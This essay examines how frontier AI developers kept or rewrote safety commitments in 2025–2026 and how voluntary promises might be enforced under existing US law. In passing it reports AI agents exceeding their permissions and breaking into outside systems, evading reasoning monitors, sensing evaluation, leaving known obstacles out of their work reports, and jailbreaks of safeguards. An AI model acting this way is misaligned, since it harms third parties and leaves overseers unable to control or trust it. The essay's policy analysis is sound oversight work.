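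xAI published a final framework and its first model card later that summer. One condition for releasing a model was that it be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, so a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed. The critic ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and noted that xAI had not replied to the criticism.

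xAI has published more since then. xAI (2025) dated its next framework 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated in it that the framework complies with that law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of hacking skills under the framework, and xAI put a further revision into effect on 30 June 2026. The timing suggests that the law did more than the Seoul promise to produce these documents, though xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

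OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The argument holds if "frontier" means the best models at the time of release. It is weaker under OpenAI's promise to the White House, because that promise covered models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, and GPT-4.1 probably was.

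The "frontier model" category can also be a poor guide to which products are risky. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, that February and published its safety report 22 days later. In May, after criticism of missing reports across the industry, the company opened a website for safety results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists the website's four sections, which cover harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether a model obeys the right instructions, but not how well a model can hack.

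### The record by model

In the table, "no public record" means the developer published nothing on the point at release. "Unconfirmed" means a test, card or safeguard may or may not have existed.

| Model | Release | Government test beforehand | System card at release | Safeguards under the developer's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, AISI received it afterwards | No, 22 days later | No public record |
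| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Unconfirmed | No | No public record |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes, American and British institutes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unconfirmed | No | No public record |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, partners only | Unconfirmed | Yes | Anthropic kept it from the public |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes, AISI | Yes | Applied, but somebody got past Fable's |
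| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 to partners, 9 July to the public | Yes, CAISI | Card exists, date unconfirmed | Applied, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes, the US government and AISI | Yes | Applied, according to OpenAI |
| Grok 4.7 | 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | AISI tested it, timing unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
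| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Yes, AISI | Yes | Applied, but a critic disputes one threshold |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | 10–18 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Yes, AISI | Yes | Applied, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026, vetted users only | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Applied, according to OpenAI |

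The dates from 13 October to 18 November come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* describes the tests of Claude Opus 4, which covered hacking skills. Free Systems' *Model Cards* includes versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Meta's Muse Spark, so Meta has published cards for at least some versions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented releases of 2026. That could be because they behave better, or because they attract more attention. Their published system cards also give critics more specific claims to dispute than they would find at a company that says little.

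### What a government test can miss

Testers can have early access to a product and still find serious flaws after its release. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. The testers could take over the computer the agent was using about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent.

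Governments rarely publish how long they had to test a model, but some private testers do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for its tests of biological risks. The organisation got the model on 26 October, 22 days before the release, and delivered its first findings four days later. With the outer layer of classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had already refused throughout, so the update added a second layer of protection.

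SecureBio had no power to delay the release, but it reported the problem early enough for OpenAI to fix it. This is good evidence that testing before release can change a model.

Government testers and a developer can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, citing AFP, reports that AISI published a study on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, in which Astra strayed from safety rules more often than both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

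The Next Web reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

Both results could be right, because ordinary programming gives a model few reasons to attack anything. AISI's result is more relevant to hacking, and OpenAI's to how most customers use the model. OpenAI gave AISI's alignment tests their own section in its card, but a reader who saw only the summary on launch day would have got a more favourable impression than AISI's study supports.

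OpenAI revised the card six days after release to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability". Publishing a card on time therefore fulfills only part of the promise, because the first version may leave out important qualifications.

### Who decides that safeguards are enough

The last column of the table depends almost entirely on the developers. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model with critical hacking skills even when only its own staff use it. For Astra, the company says it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required each model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. An internal advisory group recommended the release and OpenAI's leadership approved it. Both worked from a full report on the safeguards, but the public has only a summary of it.

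According to the summary, four private testing companies failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has since mitigated them. OpenAI also tested Astra without its outer safeguards on a fixed set of hostile hacking prompts. Astra resisted 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one prompt in twelve still worked, and an attacker can keep trying.

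The monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop a conversation automatically. For some requests from customers' software, however, the system can only send an alert. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. That reasoning is among the main things the monitors read, so this safeguard may weaken as models improve.

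Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, criticised the design of Astra because the model reportedly does some of its reasoning in internal calculations that produce no readable text. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed on the day of release that what it calls monitorability had dropped. It released the model anyway because it judged the other safeguards sufficient.

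*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. OpenAI also reported weaker resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted what the model refuses in response. The blogger praises OpenAI for reporting these results plainly but sees no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

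Anthropic faced a dispute that, like the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, was about when safeguards become necessary. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, objects that METR had just estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The objection is serious but not conclusive, because METR's estimate concerned a different, somewhat stronger internal model. If a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, it can follow its framework without adding any safeguards.

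Outsiders can quickly overturn a developer's confidence in its safeguards, as happened with Fable 5. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic considered its classifiers robust enough for a public release. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the accompanying card ran to 319 pages. Neither the card's length nor AISI's tests had settled whether the safeguards would hold, and three days after the release, the government restricted the model over a jailbreak.

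Anthropic has since relaxed its restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer of these requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. More precise classifiers could block fewer requests without weakening the safeguards, and defenders would benefit from fewer false alarms. But the outside tests mentioned in the article examined the underlying model, not the classifiers, so they can't confirm Anthropic's claim.

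### Promises that the companies rewrote

A developer can also stay in compliance with its safety framework by changing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

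Semafor described the aim of the change as avoiding a slowdown in Anthropic's development. The best argument for it is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Dario Amodei's call in September for an industry-wide slowdown is consistent with this argument.

Critics can answer that the old pledge mattered because it was unconditional. The new version lets Anthropic continue when competitors are close behind, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. The news site Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

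The change came six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company still restricted that model to selected partners, so dropping the pledge did not lead directly to a reckless release, but it removed a standard that outsiders could have used to judge the decision.

OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

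OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one company's model achieve less once people can get the same help elsewhere. This is partly true for hacking. If criminals can download an equally good model, refusing hacking requests adds little protection and may mostly inconvenience defenders.

The condition could be met repeatedly, because unprotected open-weight models with similar hacking skills tend to appear within months of a model's release. On a broad reading, OpenAI could therefore have grounds to relax its rules for each model soon after releasing it. If several companies have such clauses, each can also cite another's release to justify relaxing its own rules. The requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge any adjustment is probably the most useful limit, because it at least lets outsiders see when the company uses the exception. OpenAI presented the safeguards on Astra as stronger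 than before, not as an adjustment to match a rival.

### Work that developers stopped

Developers also held back in 2026, sometimes when it hurt their business. A commitment, an incident or outside pressure could explain each case, and each explanation would leave different evidence. A company that is keeping a commitment should stop when a condition it named in advance is met, even if nothing has gone wrong. A company responding to an incident should stop the kind of work that failed. A company that mainly fears regulators or bad publicity has most reason to stop what outsiders can see.

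The June delay of GPT-5.6 is the easiest to classify because OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI's framework did not require the delay, since the company had rated the model below its critical level.

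On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI later delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections.

This is the best case for a commitment making a difference. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development when a model was rated critical, and the company acted before it was sure Astra deserved that rating. But the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, had happened less than a month earlier, and OpenAI says it first tightened its controls because of that attack. Dated records of when staff first suspected a critical rating and when each piece of work stopped would show how much the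 framework contributed. If work continued for weeks after the first suspicion, the attack would be the better explanation.

**Training at OpenAI.** In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time partly to harden its research environments. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

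On 31 August, a month after disclosing break-ins by its own models, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already removed the pledge to pause from its policy, so that pledge can't explain the decision.

An incident is the most likely explanation for each pause, because each company stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, or something close to it. Outside pressure may have affected how long the pauses lasted and the decision to announce them. A good way to test this would be to see whether a developer that used similar test environments but had no break-ins also paused work to check them. Anthropic's pause also reduced oversight, because halting outside evaluations stops outsiders from finding problems.

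By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause nearly all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

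If the agent's escape on 20 September caused the pause, OpenAI reacted within days to an event that had done little visible harm, as a careful company should. If the summer incidents caused it, OpenAI waited until they had become public or were about to. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare break-in that same week, so publicity could plausibly have influenced the decision in either case. OpenAI's internal messages between 20 and 25 September would probably show what caused the pause.

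OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the work by then. A pause is easier to attribute to safety concerns if the company says in advance what would end it, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's confidence.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Thanh Niên, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its permitted scope and in how it reported its work to users. RedState, a conservative American site, quotes her as saying OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

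These reasons are specific and concern behaviour that had already caused trouble, since an agent that exceeded its permissions broke into the Medicare portal. The incidents therefore explain the decision fairly well. The framework explains it less well, because OpenAI has not tied the decision to a published threshold. OpenAI also faced plenty of outside pressure, since AISI published its unfavourable study of GPT-6 Astra the same day and the White House signed its accord with technology companies the day after.

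The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had drawbacks for OpenAI. A company preparing for a developers' conference would normally rather announce a new flagship than explain why it has none, and the decision gave critics an example of a model OpenAI could not make safe enough in time. The commercial harm may have been small, though, because GPT-6.1 Astra improved on earlier models only in some respects, GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and a successor was ready within two months.

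The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a partial test of whether OpenAI was applying a fixed standard. If it was, the new model should do clearly better than GPT-6.1 Astra on the two failings Jain named. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, has a section on "blocker deception". In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

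OpenAI may not have lowered its standard, because GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse. Running the same tests on all three models would show whether it was. OpenAI would also have to say how tightly it restricted GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company after September, because the known break-ins by its agents happened during its own training and testing. If staff continued to run the model as before, keeping it from customers would have protected the public from only part of the danger.

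## How a voluntary commitment can become enforceable

The day after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, six American companies signed a new set of promises at the White House. No statute requires them to keep these promises, but some older laws on advertising, contracts and investment could make a developer's public promise binding.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

News reports call the document the companies signed either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that these are the title and subtitle of the same one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon's founder and the head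 of AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

The accord has four layers. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor each model during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The other three are an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all meant to make sure those controls work.

The accord's wording is weaker than this summary suggests. A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe each company should implement" the four layers. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards, so on a strict reading, a company could keep its word just by attending the meetings. The accord also sets no auditor or testing method,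 so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

It was unclear at first who would oversee the accord. On 5 October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the president's new task force a role in enforcing it. By the middle of the month, the task force had a working group on the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting or fixing incidents. They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

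The promises became more precise in December. CNA reports that, besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and announce how they would put the controls in place by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These dates should make it possible to tell whether a company is late, provided that it or the White House publishes what the company has done.

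The accord still has no penalty for a company that misses the dates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that nobody has settled who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects it from legal action, or what happens if a new developer never signs. The signatories suggested only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

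### A broken promise that harms nobody

Suppose a developer states on its website that it submits every new model to CAISI for testing before release. In May 2027 a rival announces a launch, and the developer rushes out a model without submitting it to CAISI. The statement stays on the website. The model works well, and nobody uses it in an attack.

The accord would be no help here, because none of its four layers includes testing by the government. If the promise were also in the developer's safety framework, California could sue under SB 53, and a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice might have to explain itself to the AI Office. Assume that the promise appears only on the website. The other routes are then:

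| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | The statement was likely to mislead customers about something important to them | A binding order and, in many states, penalties |
| Private contract | A customer whose contract contains the promise | The developer broke it | An exit from the contract, or compensation |
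| Government purchasing | The agency, the Justice Department or a whistleblower | The contract required testing and, for triple damages, the developer knowingly made a false claim for payment | Cancellation, or three times the government's loss |
| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | The developer misled investors about something important | Penalties, or compensation for a fall in the share price |
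| Export controls | Commerce Department | A national-security reason | A licence requirement |
| Market pressure | Rivals, staff, customers | Usually nothing | Lost sales, resignations, bad publicity |

### Deceptive statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer suffered harm.

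The FTC's 2002 case against Microsoft is a close precedent. The agency alleged that Microsoft had overstated the security of Passport, an online login and payment service, although it had found no break-in. Microsoft settled and accepted a 20-year order that required it to run a security programme and get an outside assessment every two years.

In the example, the statement on the website became false when the untested model went on sale. The FTC would still need to show that customers cared about the statement. Good evidence would be a hospital's decision to choose the developer because of CAISI's testing. A student's use of the model for essays probably wouldn't help.

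The remedy is fairly weak for a first offence. The FTC can usually order the company to stop but can't fine it, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of winning refunds in court. Breaking an FTC order is much more expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. The developer in the example would therefore probably pay nothing for releasing its first untested model, but it could pay a lot for the second if it had accepted an FTC order in between.

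State attorneys general enforce similar laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that each state filed in its own courts and that Florida had sued in June. Texas has brought a similar case under its deceptive-trade law. OpenAI responds in Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* that it has worked with experts to reduce risks and build more safeguards.

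These cases are mostly about children and vulnerable users, although the eight states also cite cybersecurity incidents. The states will have to persuade courts that calling a chatbot safe was misleading, which is highly disputable. A claim that CAISI tested a particular model would be much easier to prove or disprove.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official said the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

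Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists marketing materials and says the FTC plans to question top executives. Both articles rely on Axios for these details, and the FTC has confirmed only that it sent the demands.

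The FTC's interest in marketing suggests that it is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did, as it would in a deception case. It may also be considering whether their practices were unfair, which requires actual or likely substantial harm but not a false statement. The break-ins by the companies' agents don't fit either theory easily. Victims such as Hugging Face were harmed because an agent attacked them, whether or not they had read the developer's advertising.

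Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later, the FTC still had not publicly named any promise it thought a company had broken.

Much will depend on Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and is a vice chair of the president's task force. Baker Botts reports that he has promised to enforce existing law strictly but warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He may therefore be more willing to enforce promises companies have already made than to support new duties.

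### Contracts and government purchasing

A promise to the general public isn't normally a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. A bank could make the testing promise enforceable by writing it into its own contract with the developer. If the developer then supplied an untested model, the bank could claim compensation, and it could end the contract if the terms allowed. Since the bank lost nothing in the example, it would probably receive little money, and the right to end the contract would be worth more. Small customers usually have to accept a developer's standard terms and couldn't get such a clause.

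The US government has more bargaining power and a stronger law. Suppose an agency's contract required CAISI testing and the developer billed the agency for an untested model, knowing it had not met the requirement. Under the False Claims Act, the government could recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, if the requirement mattered to its decision to pay. An employee who knew about the fraud could bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies.

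Government purchasing can also affect what other customers expect. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which covers only companies that sell to the state but could set expectations in the wider market. This route works only if an agency has already put the clause in its contract, and even then the agency may hesitate to cancel a model that its staff use every day.

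CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security, offers a model for a stricter agreement. The former negotiator explains that by law CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective and verifiable, and the government must be able to monitor and enforce them. The promise in the example would be easy to verify, since CAISI knows which models it has received. But companies accept CFIUS's terms because they want a deal to go through and the president can block it. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, so the government has less to bargain with.

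### Statements to investors

Securities law covers what a company tells the people who buy its shares. It already applies to Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, and it will matter more for OpenAI, which was preparing for a public listing in October, according to The Free Press Journal.

Suppose the developer in the example sells shares to the public for the first time in autumn 2027, and its prospectus repeats the false claim that CAISI tests every model before release. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors could sue over the claim without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They would have to show that the claim was material, and they could recover money only if the share price fell on the news that it was false. Even if the price didn't fall, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act, because it doesn't need to show that investors lost money.

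The case would be harder if the share sale came before the untested release. The promise may have been honest when the company published the prospectus, so investors would need to find a later statement that repeated it after it had become false. They would then usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Lawyers can also make a prospectus safer by wording promises as opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that copied the accord's "believe" and "should" into its prospectus would be difficult to sue over those statements.

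The case against SolarWinds shows that a security promise can support a claim that a company misled investors, even when the promise isn't in a financial filing. Russian hackers had used the company's software to get into its customers' networks, and the SEC sued in 2023. A judge dismissed most of the case the next year but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website had misled investors. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, which shows that new officials can abandon such a claim even after a court has allowed it.

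Crowell & Moring notes that an advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. If the SEC adopted the recommendation, a company that told investors about its board committee under the accord would risk a lawsuit if the committee never met.

### Official discretion

Officials can also punish a company without proving that it broke a promise, as the Commerce Department did when it put export controls on Fable 5. In the example, Commerce could demand an export licence the morning after the release. It would have to cite national security, not the statement on the website, and that case would be weak if the model had done no harm. The developer might still submit its next model to CAISI to avoid that risk.

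Informal instructions can have a similar effect. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems and prevent a repeat (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He cited no law requiring this, but a developer that depends on the government for export permission and contracts has good reason to cooperate.

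The Cato Institute objects that such discretion lets the executive punish developers with little justification. Officials could also overlook a broken promise by a company they favour. Either way, other developers would learn more about staying on good terms with the administration than about which promises they must keep.

### Rivals, staff and customers

A competitor can sue over false advertising that cost it sales, so a rival that spent a month on CAISI's tests and lost a contract to the developer that skipped them would have a reasonable claim. Rivals take a greater risk if they act as a group. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to set standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the signatories agreed to stop doing business with a company that had skipped its tests, they might face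 a similar suit.

Employees would probably be the first to know that the developer hadn't sent the model to CAISI. They could tell officials or journalists, or resign. Customers who cared about the tests could then leave, but many would probably stay if they liked the model and it had caused no trouble.

Over time, courts might expect the same care from developers that never promised anything. Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards of care, which courts use to judge whether a company was negligent. The Cato Institute thinks the accord could become an industry standard this way, but expects this to happen slowly. This would partly solve the problem of newcomers that haven't signed. But it wouldn't help in the example, because a negligence claim requires an injury.

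### Whether general law is enough

The Cato Institute considers public promises a good alternative to detailed regulation. Companies can change their methods as the technology changes and choose auditors without a government licence, while the FTC can still punish them for breaking those promises. Audits may also reveal a weakness before it causes damage. If something goes wrong, the audit reports would help a court distinguish recklessness from an unforeseeable accident.

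General law probably covers a specific, factual promise that was still public when the company broke it, even if nobody was hurt. But developers have made few such promises. The red-teaming promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for example, doesn't say how long the tests should last. A developer that hired two outside experts for an afternoon could claim to have complied, and the FTC would struggle to prove otherwise.

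A company can also withdraw a promise. If the developer in the example had deleted the statement the night before the release, new customers would have had little basis for a complaint, but earlier customers might have had a better case. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, partly because it had applied a looser privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. By analogy, a customer who had already paid for a year's access could argue that the old promise still applied to them. No court appears to have ruled on this argument for promises about AI testing.

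Both supporters and critics of the accord have reason to worry about how much discretion it leaves officials. The Cato Institute fears that the government will punish companies arbitrarily, while the former CFIUS negotiator thinks nothing compels companies to change. Both could be right, because the accord neither limits the government's powers nor gives companies a clear duty. A written list of breaches and their consequences would address much of both complaints.

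The critics have the stronger case about the accord as signed. The dates agreed in December make the accord somewhat easier to enforce, because a company that publicly claimed to have hired an auditor when it hadn't would be making a false statement of fact. A company that admitted it was late would face much less legal risk.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A voluntary commitment can be enforced only against a company that made it. If the developer in the example paid a penalty for the untested model while a rival that had never mentioned CAISI paid nothing, other developers' lawyers would probably advise them to say less about testing.

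In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so an activist could sue over them as false advertising. Nike blamed the ruling for its decision to withhold its next corporate responsibility report, which left the public with less information about the factories. It settled the case in 2003 and resumed publishing such reports in 2005.

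There is little evidence so far that legal risk has had this effect on AI developers. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, before the FTC opened its inquiry, and competition seems to explain that decision better. In December all six signatories accepted dates for parts of the accord, although Anthropic and OpenAI had received the FTC's demands two months earlier. But the promises were mild and the White House had asked for them, so they are weak evidence that companies would volunteer more demanding ones.

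Privacy law offers a partial solution. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal data to post a privacy policy and follow it, so a company can't escape liability by staying silent. SB 53 takes the same approach to safety frameworks. Neither law prevents vague wording. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the FTC gradually moved beyond enforcing companies' own promises, and that its settlements came to set minimum standards for everyone. This took more than a decade, which would be a long time to wait for standards on models whose hacking skills double every few months.

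A requirement to publish facts would probably discourage developers less than penalties for broken promises. With each release, a developer could be required to state which government body had tested the model, on what dates and in which version. The developer could still release an untested model, but would have to tell customers that it was untested. The FTC already knows how to pursue false statements of this kind.
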